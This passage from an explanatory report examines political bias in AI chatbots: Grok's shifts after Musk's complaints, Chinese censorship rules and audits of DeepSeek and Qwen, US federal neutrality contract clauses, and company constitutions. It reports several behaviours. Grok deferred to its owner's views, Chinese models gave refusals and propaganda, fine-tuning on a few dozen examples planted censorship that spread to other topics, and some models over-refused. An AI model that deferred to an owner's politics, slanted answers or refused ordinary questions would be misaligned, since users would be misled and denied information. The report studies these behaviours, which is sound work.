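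Grok's answers often followed Musk's complaints more closely than any new evidence. In the Times test, the version from 16 May declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". Deaths and incidents are different measures, so the last two answers could both be true. But between 16 May and 6 July, Grok's instructions changed while the facts about violence since 2016 stayed nearly the same.

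Truth-seeking cannot settle questions that depend on values, such as what most threatens Western civilisation. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". The radio station WUSF (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and that the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his main concerns.

Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes adopted Musk's views without being instructed to. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that the model looked up his position before answering questions such as whether humans should colonise Mars. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align with them. Willison reports that xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come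 from Grok's "independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner simply because it can identify who made it.

### Grok in late 2026

In October 2026 a research team called Convovo tested whether Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol would recommend candidates in the midterm elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the researchers used the companies' APIs, with web search on, and covered 479 races for Congress and governor. They asked each model three times per race whom to vote for, and told it to name one candidate without hedging.

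| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When Grok chose a candidate from one of the two main parties, it chose the Republican 92% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time, so OpenAI's model was at least as one-sided. But both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, so few ordinary users would have seen these recommendations.

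Grok's preference depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 43. This version changed two things at once, but it suggests that the web pages Grok found influenced its choices. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Grok relied partly on conservative sources. But *Inside AI’s election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races, found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*.

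Hidden instructions may also have contributed. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. This text might contain only technical directions for using search or also political guidance. More than a year after xAI promised to publish its prompts, outsiders still could not check all the instructions Grok received.

Another recent test was more favourable to Grok. Vetto, a small company, tested models' neutrality in 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages with another model playing the user. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 34% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models judged the conversations and may share political biases, but the result is still evidence in xAI's favour.

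The largest recent study concerns Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of the Democrats, the Grokipedia biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's.

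Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Posztos found that the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. This was true on both sites, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies therefore moved further left there, and the most conservative politicians' moved further right, which differs from the favouritism toward Republicans that the earlier result suggests. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no additional slant.

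## China: models required to uphold the ruling party's values

xAI chose Grok's political instructions itself and could change them at will, but a Chinese developer has to meet political requirements set by the government. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the mainland public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party, which has governed China since 1949, announced these twelve values in 2012. They include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom, so the phrase alone tells a developer little about what a model may say.

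Article 4 specifically prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

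The regulator can fine companies or shut them down, and its teams audit how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in mid-2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

### The standard and its pass rates

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), translates these prohibitions into numerical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to release a chatbot has good reason to comply.

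The standard lists 31 types of risk. The first eight are classed as violations of core socialist values and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
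|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to produce risky content | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
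| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a developer cannot pass by adding a filter to a model with no political training. The standard also suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again.

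The limit on wrongful refusals also affects political content. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that declined to discuss any of these would fail, so the developer has to make it answer within the content rules, which favours approved answers over refusals.

Developers must update their test questions at least once a month and their list of at least 10,000 prohibited keywords at least once a week. They must also reassess a model after each major update. So what counts as an acceptable answer can change within weeks, without a new law. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

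The main changes in 2026 concerned labelling, particular sectors and humanlike AI rather than the party's values. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement that year to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. Rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created characters before that date.

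### Trained behaviour and outside filters

Developers comply partly by filtering the pretraining text and fine-tuning the model on examples that human reviewers have approved. They also run separate software that checks what users type and what the model writes. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), such software can interrupt or overwrite an answer in DeepSeek's official app.

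Researchers can sometimes tell from the form of a response whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 sensitive topics through the company's API. In some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which came from a filter. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) notes that Alibaba's platform has a similar message, "data_inspection_failed".

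These filters run on the company's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads a model's weights. The effects of training are, and they can be large, as they were in R1, released in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, after removing questions that American models classed as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright. For the rest, it skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has been part of the country "since ancient times".

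The researchers chose questions on which R1 failed, so this set cannot show how often it fails in general. They then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 failed every question on 66 of the topics. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave a stock answer or refused on only 13.4% of the original 10,030 questions. The two models come from the same company, so the difference probably reflects choices made late in R1's training.

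Training a model to behave this way takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. The behaviour also spread to other sensitive topics, much as training GPT-4.1 on partisan economics answers affected its answers about crime. Qwen is a Chinese model, so it may already have tended toward such answers, and an American model might need more examples.

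### Refusals, errors and official narratives

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most models the full set 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, at 8% to 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

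These differences could have causes other than regulation, such as weaker technology or censored Chinese training text. But the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against a general lack of ability. The Chinese models also refused far more than the American ones when asked in English. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu rightly don't claim that regulation caused the differences, because ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

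Counting refusals can miss a more effective form of control, which is answering with propaganda. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 16 pointed political questions in Chinese to several generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Another model scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
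| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On matched questions about Western events, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970, the models scored about 1. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated the newest Qwen as completely open. The trend is less certain than the overall level because there were only sixteen questions and the scores were high from the start. Still, one would expect this shift from a standard that penalises unnecessary refusals, though Frank did not test that explanation.

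Chinese models differ in how often they repeat party propaganda. Human reviewers found it in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers to a larger set of Chinese questions, but in none of GLM-4's. GLM-4, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate 88% of the time.

The language of the question can also change the result greatly. Naseh and colleagues asked questions in English and found almost no censorship in a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In Frank's test, 78% of the same model's Chinese answers contained propaganda. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports a similar pattern in a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. NIST is part of a government that competes with China in AI, but independent researchers have found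 the same difference between languages.

### Chinese models abroad

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that offer no service to the mainland public, so Chinese law does not require a chatbot in Kenya or Estonia to uphold socialist values. But a company that trains one set of weights for the Chinese market and then publishes it also exports the political training. This could affect many other models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

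Some of the effects go beyond Chinese domestic politics. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on questions about Estonian security and concluded that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers", as Sarah Cook reports for the think tank CEPA. DeepSeek also refused a harmless request from Pan and Xu for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

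Official Chinese positions also reach foreign models through pretraining text. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that found material from China's state-controlled media in open training data and found that it affects American models as well. There is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. A government that controls a large share of the text in a language can influence models without regulating their developers.

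### Retraining R1

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove the party's censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to eWeek, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, the original R1 restated China's claim to the island, while R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation.

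R1-1776 never refused or gave a stock answer to any of the 10,030 questions Naseh and colleagues asked it, so by that measure the change was complete. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776*, its description of the model, that the model kept its mathematical and reasoning abilities.

R1-1776's answers were not always accurate, however. It wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When the researchers got the original R1 to answer the same questions, GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of comparisons. So the original could often give the facts it had been trained to withhold, and the retraining may have introduced some errors. The test also checked only for refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed the subtler slant that Frank measured in Qwen.

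Frank tried a different method, removing the internal signal that separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones. This stopped the refusals but didn't reliably make the answers accurate. In three models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The results were worse in Qwen3-8B, where 39% of answers described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of the Tiananmen protests, and only 1% were accurate. In that model, the signal for political sensitivity seems to overlap with knowledge of the events.

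### The government's justification

The Chinese government presents these rules as a matter of safety and orderly development. Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to encouraging innovation. The standard's introduction describes generative AI as convenient but a source of many new risks that make minimum safety requirements urgent. An article in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, translated by Cowhig (2026), presents the rule of law in cybersecurity as a way to safeguard AI's "sound development".

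On this view, subversion and separatism are hazards like terrorism, fraud or invasion of privacy, and a company with millions of users is responsible for preventing them. Much of the standard would be uncontroversial elsewhere, including its rules on personal data and protections for children. But it also treats harm to the national image as a safety risk. An accurate answer about the Tiananmen killings can harm that image, so here the rules put the government's reputation ahead of users' interest in knowing what happened.

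### Countries where power changes hands

The Chinese case is good evidence that a government can get an entire industry to train models toward its values. The regulator needs a list of prohibited content, numerical targets such as pass rates on test questions, and the power to keep a product off the market, but it doesn't have to build a model or understand its weights. A newly elected government with the same powers could change the test questions to reflect its own values and leave the required pass rates in place.

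The Communist Party has held power throughout the development of language models, so China offers no example of developers refitting their models to a new ruling party. The closest parallel is R1-1776, where removing the old behaviour was easier than ensuring accurate answers. A government also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so after an election, models trained to the previous government's requirements would remain in use alongside the new ones.

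China's rules are also much stricter than the slight default lean Hendrycks suggested. They prohibit certain content even when a user asks for it, and Chinese models have withheld basic facts as well as favoured certain opinions. The effects of these rules are therefore a poor guide to what a mild partisan default would do.

A democracy would also have courts, opposition parties and a free press to challenge such rules, and the American rules on political neutrality cover only models that the federal government buys. But people can challenge only what they notice. Pan and Xu point out that a chatbot withholding information is less obvious than a blocked website, because the chatbot usually still gives some kind of reply. Voters in a democracy could miss the omission just as easily.

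## United States: federal purchasing rules on ideological neutrality

The American rules on political neutrality apply to developers through federal contracts. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and still sell to everyone else, whereas China's regulator can keep a chatbot from the public. Trump set the American terms in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it without one.

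### The order and its two principles

The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is a label for policies meant to help groups that institutions have often excluded. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

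Read literally, that last exception lets a vendor sell the government a model with a political slant, provided the vendor is open about it. The order directs the budget office to let vendors satisfy the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. Most models probably pick up their lean from pretraining text, and a developer who never chose that lean has not intentionally encoded it.

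The order's opening section is less lenient. It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no other. Its description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, so a vendor has to guess whether a model breaks the rule just by using one of these concepts to explain something.

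A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't fix it and the agency ends the contract, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the model.

### What the budget office asks vendors to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, issued guidance on the order on 11 December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they buy a language model:

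- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, usually called a model card or system card
- instructions or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

Agencies can ask vendors for more information if they plan a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. They may request the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation. They may also ask which outputs the vendor's filters block, what training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The last question would apply to a model trained to meet China's standard. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

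The guidance names one kind of political test, the prompt pair. A tester sends the model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them, and compares the answers. If the model writes a confident essay for one side and a hedged one for the other, it has failed to treat the two sides alike.

But Vought sets no pass mark, whereas China's standard requires specific percentages of acceptable answers. A vendor may have to hand over its results and explain its method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's article *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* therefore presents the guidance as a set of disclosure duties. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying only weak scrutiny to existing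 contracts. The first criticism is serious because a model's measured political lean depends so much on the test that a vendor can choose one on which its model looks centrist.

Under the guidance, agencies must describe the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Unless the budget director extends it, the guidance will expire after two years, in December 2027, more than a year before the next president takes office.

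### The terms in actual contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to the department's contracting officers, contains a complete contract clause for them to use. Under the clause, which does not mention DEI, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

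The contractor must test for political and demographic bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check at least once a year that the model still complies. It must also give advance written notice of changes to training data, safety policies or content moderation that could affect neutrality. If the department finds a serious failure, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for the contractor to correct the problem at its own expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the model, and record poor performance that counts against the contractor in later bids. The department can also end the contract.

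These procedures are workable, but the clause's two main requirements, factual accuracy and equal treatment of viewpoints, can conflict, and the clause does not state which takes priority. For example, an accurate answer about the causes of global warming disadvantages the view that human activity has little to do with it.

The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October that made compliance with the two principles mandatory and supplied three templates, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The office that needs a model uses the first template to choose how much disclosure to require. The second has wording that tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third has wording for the contract. Each part of the military may adapt the templates to the risk of a purchase, so the army and the navy could set different terms for the same model.

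### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its standard terms affect a large share of vendors. It wrote three versions of its AI clause in 2026, and the changes between them are the best record of industry's objections.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and was stricter than Trump's order. It repeated the reference to DEI but left out the exception for partisan judgements that users request or can readily discover. GSA could test a model at any time for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chose, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. A vendor could therefore have to pay for the removal of a model that failed an undisclosed test for an undefined quality.

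Another provision would have required vendors, when asked, to make their systems implement "to the maximum extent possible" any AI directives that the budget office issued during the contract. A new administration could then have changed the values required of models that agencies had already bought by issuing a new directive.

GSA published a second draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft protects trade secrets and no longer refers to DEI. Before charging a vendor decommissioning costs, the government would have to give it specific written notice of the violation and enough information to understand the finding. The draft still bans favouring "ideological dogmas" but does not define the term.

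Companies still objected in more than 75 comments, described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, whose software platform runs models from other companies, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of open-model developers, who may have no dealings with the government and would be unable to meet its terms. A coalition of contractors warned that its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality". Several companies considered the phrase "unbiased AI principles" too vague.

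The complaint about vagueness is well founded, since researchers disagree about how to measure political lean and trivial changes in wording can reverse a model's answers. The complaint about control is only partly convincing, because a platform company that cannot retrain someone else's model can usually still write its system prompt. xAI's changes to Grok show how much a prompt alone can change a model's political answers.

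GSA released the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. The clause no longer bans encoding partisan or ideological judgements.

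| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems generally | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying |
| Ideology named | DEI | None | None |
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Develop and monitor the model under both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
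| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | All reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and as a contract term. GSA could not drop the requirement entirely because Trump's order still binds every agency. Vendors must still provide documents about the principles on request and have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

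GSA also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people, and that officials might use it to exclude whatever they decided was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the earlier ones, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

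In the final clause, GSA made the vendor's duty milder and limited the financial penalty, but it left officials wide discretion over how to judge a model and gave them more freedom to suspend its use than either draft did. The terms may change again. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and that a formal rulemaking will follow.

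### One question under two governments

President Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023 that took nearly the opposite view of equity. It warned that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", as Brookings quotes it, and called for protection against unlawful discrimination, particularly in the government's own use of AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and called Biden's focus on equity "toxic" ideology. His budget office replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI in April 2025, as the Department of Energy notes.

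An invented example shows what this reversal could mean for a vendor. An official at a federal housing agency asks a model why mortgage lenders reject Black applicants more often than white ones. In the agency's records, lenders reject 18% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, a gap of eight percentage points. Among applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories, the gap is two points.

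A vendor trying to please the Biden administration would train the model to emphasize discrimination. The answer might suggest that lenders treat similar applicants differently, which could explain the remaining two points. It might add that the other six points partly reflect past discrimination in jobs and housing, which left many Black families with less wealth and weaker credit histories. It would also warn the official that software trained on these records could learn to repeat the pattern.

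After July 2025, the same vendor would have reason to rewrite the answer. The new version would begin with income, debt and credit history, which account for six of the eight points. It would describe the other two points as unexplained and list discrimination as one possible cause, along with differences between applicants that the records do not capture. It would either leave out systemic racism and unconscious bias unless the official asked about them, or attribute them to particular researchers as disputed theories. It might also drop the unrequested warning about software.

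Both answers would pass a test of factual accuracy, since they give the same figures and neither contains a false statement. But they differ in which causes come first and how far back the explanation goes, so a judge looking for political slant might place them on opposite sides.

Neither president's order dictates these exact answers. Biden's order also covered safety, privacy, workers and many other subjects, and its passages on discrimination did not require chatbots to explain social problems in any particular way. Trump's order condemns suppressing facts about race, so a model that hid the remaining two-point gap would violate it. Much of the change would come from the vendor guessing which answers its largest customer wanted. The final GSA clause gives the vendor less reason to make that guess, because it no longer names DEI, but a vendor that expects to be tested for "unsolicited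 ideological content" may still prefer the second answer.

The vendor could make the change with a new system prompt for federal users, or by retraining the model on pairs of answers with the second version marked as better. Retraining to satisfy a rule about DEI could also alter answers that no official had complained about, because the slant can spread to other topics, as it did from race to science in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

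### Neutrality or the government's own ideology

The administration says it is asking for neutrality and is not trying to impose conservative views. As evidence, the order cites models that sacrificed accuracy to social goals. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

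The evidence that most models start left of centre also helps the administration's case. If a model already favours one side, asking its developer to remove the slant is not the same as demanding a slant the other way. The rules contain no list of approved opinions and don't require a model to praise Trump or defend Republican policy, and a user can still ask for a left-wing argument. The Energy Department's wording would protect a Democrat from a right-wing model as well as a Republican from a left-wing one.

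The order's examples, however, suggest that it is not neutral. It treats systemic racism and unconscious bias as parts of an ideology, though both are also subjects of academic research, and it mentions no comparable idea from the right. Trump was openly partisan at the signing, saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings accuses the White House of pressing companies to align their products with conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

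The critics are right about the order's preamble and Trump's remarks, but the contract terms have become more even-handed with each revision. The choice of judge is still partisan, because officials who answer to the president decide whether an answer is neutral. A Democratic administration could keep the final GSA clause unchanged and have its own officials look for a different kind of "ideological content". They might object to the second mortgage answer because it leaves out past discrimination. Using companies' own definitions of neutrality instead would raise the question of why a company should be the judge.

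### Have chatbots moved with Washington?

The best available comparison found little change in chatbots' political leanings. Brookings tested seven chatbots around September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term. Five were mainstream products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok), and two came from conservative social media companies. The researchers used the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They copied the wording of Rozado's 2024 study so that they could compare results, asked each question three times, and kept the most common answer.

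When the mainstream chatbots answered at all, they remained left-leaning, except Grok. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. The researchers found no evidence that the other companies had made their models more conservative to suit the new government. Several of those companies had courted Trump in other ways. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for "too much censorship" on its platforms, and Apple's chief executive gave the president a plaque on a 24-karat gold base.

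The two conservative chatbots were Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's company. Arya fell into Pew's most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative", but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently and sometimes garbled the options. Truth Search cited a small group of mostly conservative outlets but scored on the left on both tests. It runs on technology from Perplexity, and its owners seem to have changed the sources without changing the model's views.

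The researchers tested the chatbots after Trump signed his order but before the budget office issued its guidance and GSA drafted a clause, so the study can show that developers did not rush to please the new government, but not how they responded to the contract terms. It could also have missed companies responding to political pressure by making their chatbots refuse more questions, because a refusal does not count as a move to the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused far more of the questions than the version before it.

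More recent evidence doesn't show a general shift to the right either. In Convovo's test of October 2026, more than a year after Trump signed his order, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol overwhelmingly chose Democrats. The test has no earlier result for comparison, and OpenAI may treat federal customers differently. But this result would be unlikely if OpenAI had retrained its main model to please the administration.

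Brookings points out that the industry has no shared test of political bias. Unless researchers run the same test on every major release, a gradual shift would be hard to detect and even harder to attribute to the government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious clash between the government and an AI company in 2026 was over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, not the political lean of their answers. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told agencies to stop using the company's technology. Officials also called Anthropic "woke", which made the dispute sound like part of the campaign against biased models.

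The dispute overlapped with the purchasing rules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's March draft just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited those systems from refusing a task because of a vendor's own policies. These terms would have imposed the government's position in the Anthropic dispute on every other vendor. Crowell & Moring reports that in June GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

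The Defense Department also removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and the federal appeals court in Washington has since backed that decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* explains that the court relied on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The government could therefore exclude a major developer without using the neutrality rules or finding any political bias.

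Law360 warns that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If an official pressed a vendor to change its model's answers on race or immigration, the vendor might comply without telling anyone, for fear of losing its contracts.

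## Even-handed defaults and letting users choose a viewpoint

A developer that doesn't want its model to follow the party in power can aim for a default that treats opposing views alike, or it can let users choose a political viewpoint. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to even-handed defaults. Their own tests suggest they have nearly achieved this, but several outside tests still find a lean to the left, especially in OpenAI's models.

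### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how their models should behave in a long public document, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier (2026) explain in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that developers can use such a document to write training examples, guide a model's reasoning and grade its answers. McMullan and Frazier know of no other company that publishes a stand-alone document of this kind.

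Under the January 2026 version of the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Like a professional who deals with the public, it should not, by default, offer its own opinion on subjects such as abortion. A business that builds on Claude can change this default, for example to let students practise debating. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude but concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

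Anthropic also trains Claude toward character traits meant to keep it even-handed, and adds rules about political topics to the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that these rules discourage unsolicited opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Under these rules, Claude should also be able to pass an "ideological Turing test", which means describing a position well enough that its supporters would accept the description as their own.

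OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, and never steer users toward an agenda. McMullan and Frazier observe that it reads more like case law because it pairs each principle with sample prompts and acceptable and unacceptable answers.

Company employees wrote most of both documents. McMullan and Frazier point out that no democratic process approved them and no independent body settles disputes about their meaning. An even-handed default is therefore still a private company's choice, though it leaves the company less room to promote its own politics than a partisan default would. McMullan and Frazier also argue that a US law forcing a company to write an ideology into its constitution would probably violate the First Amendment, although the government may refuse to buy a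 model whose values it dislikes.

### How the companies measure even-handedness

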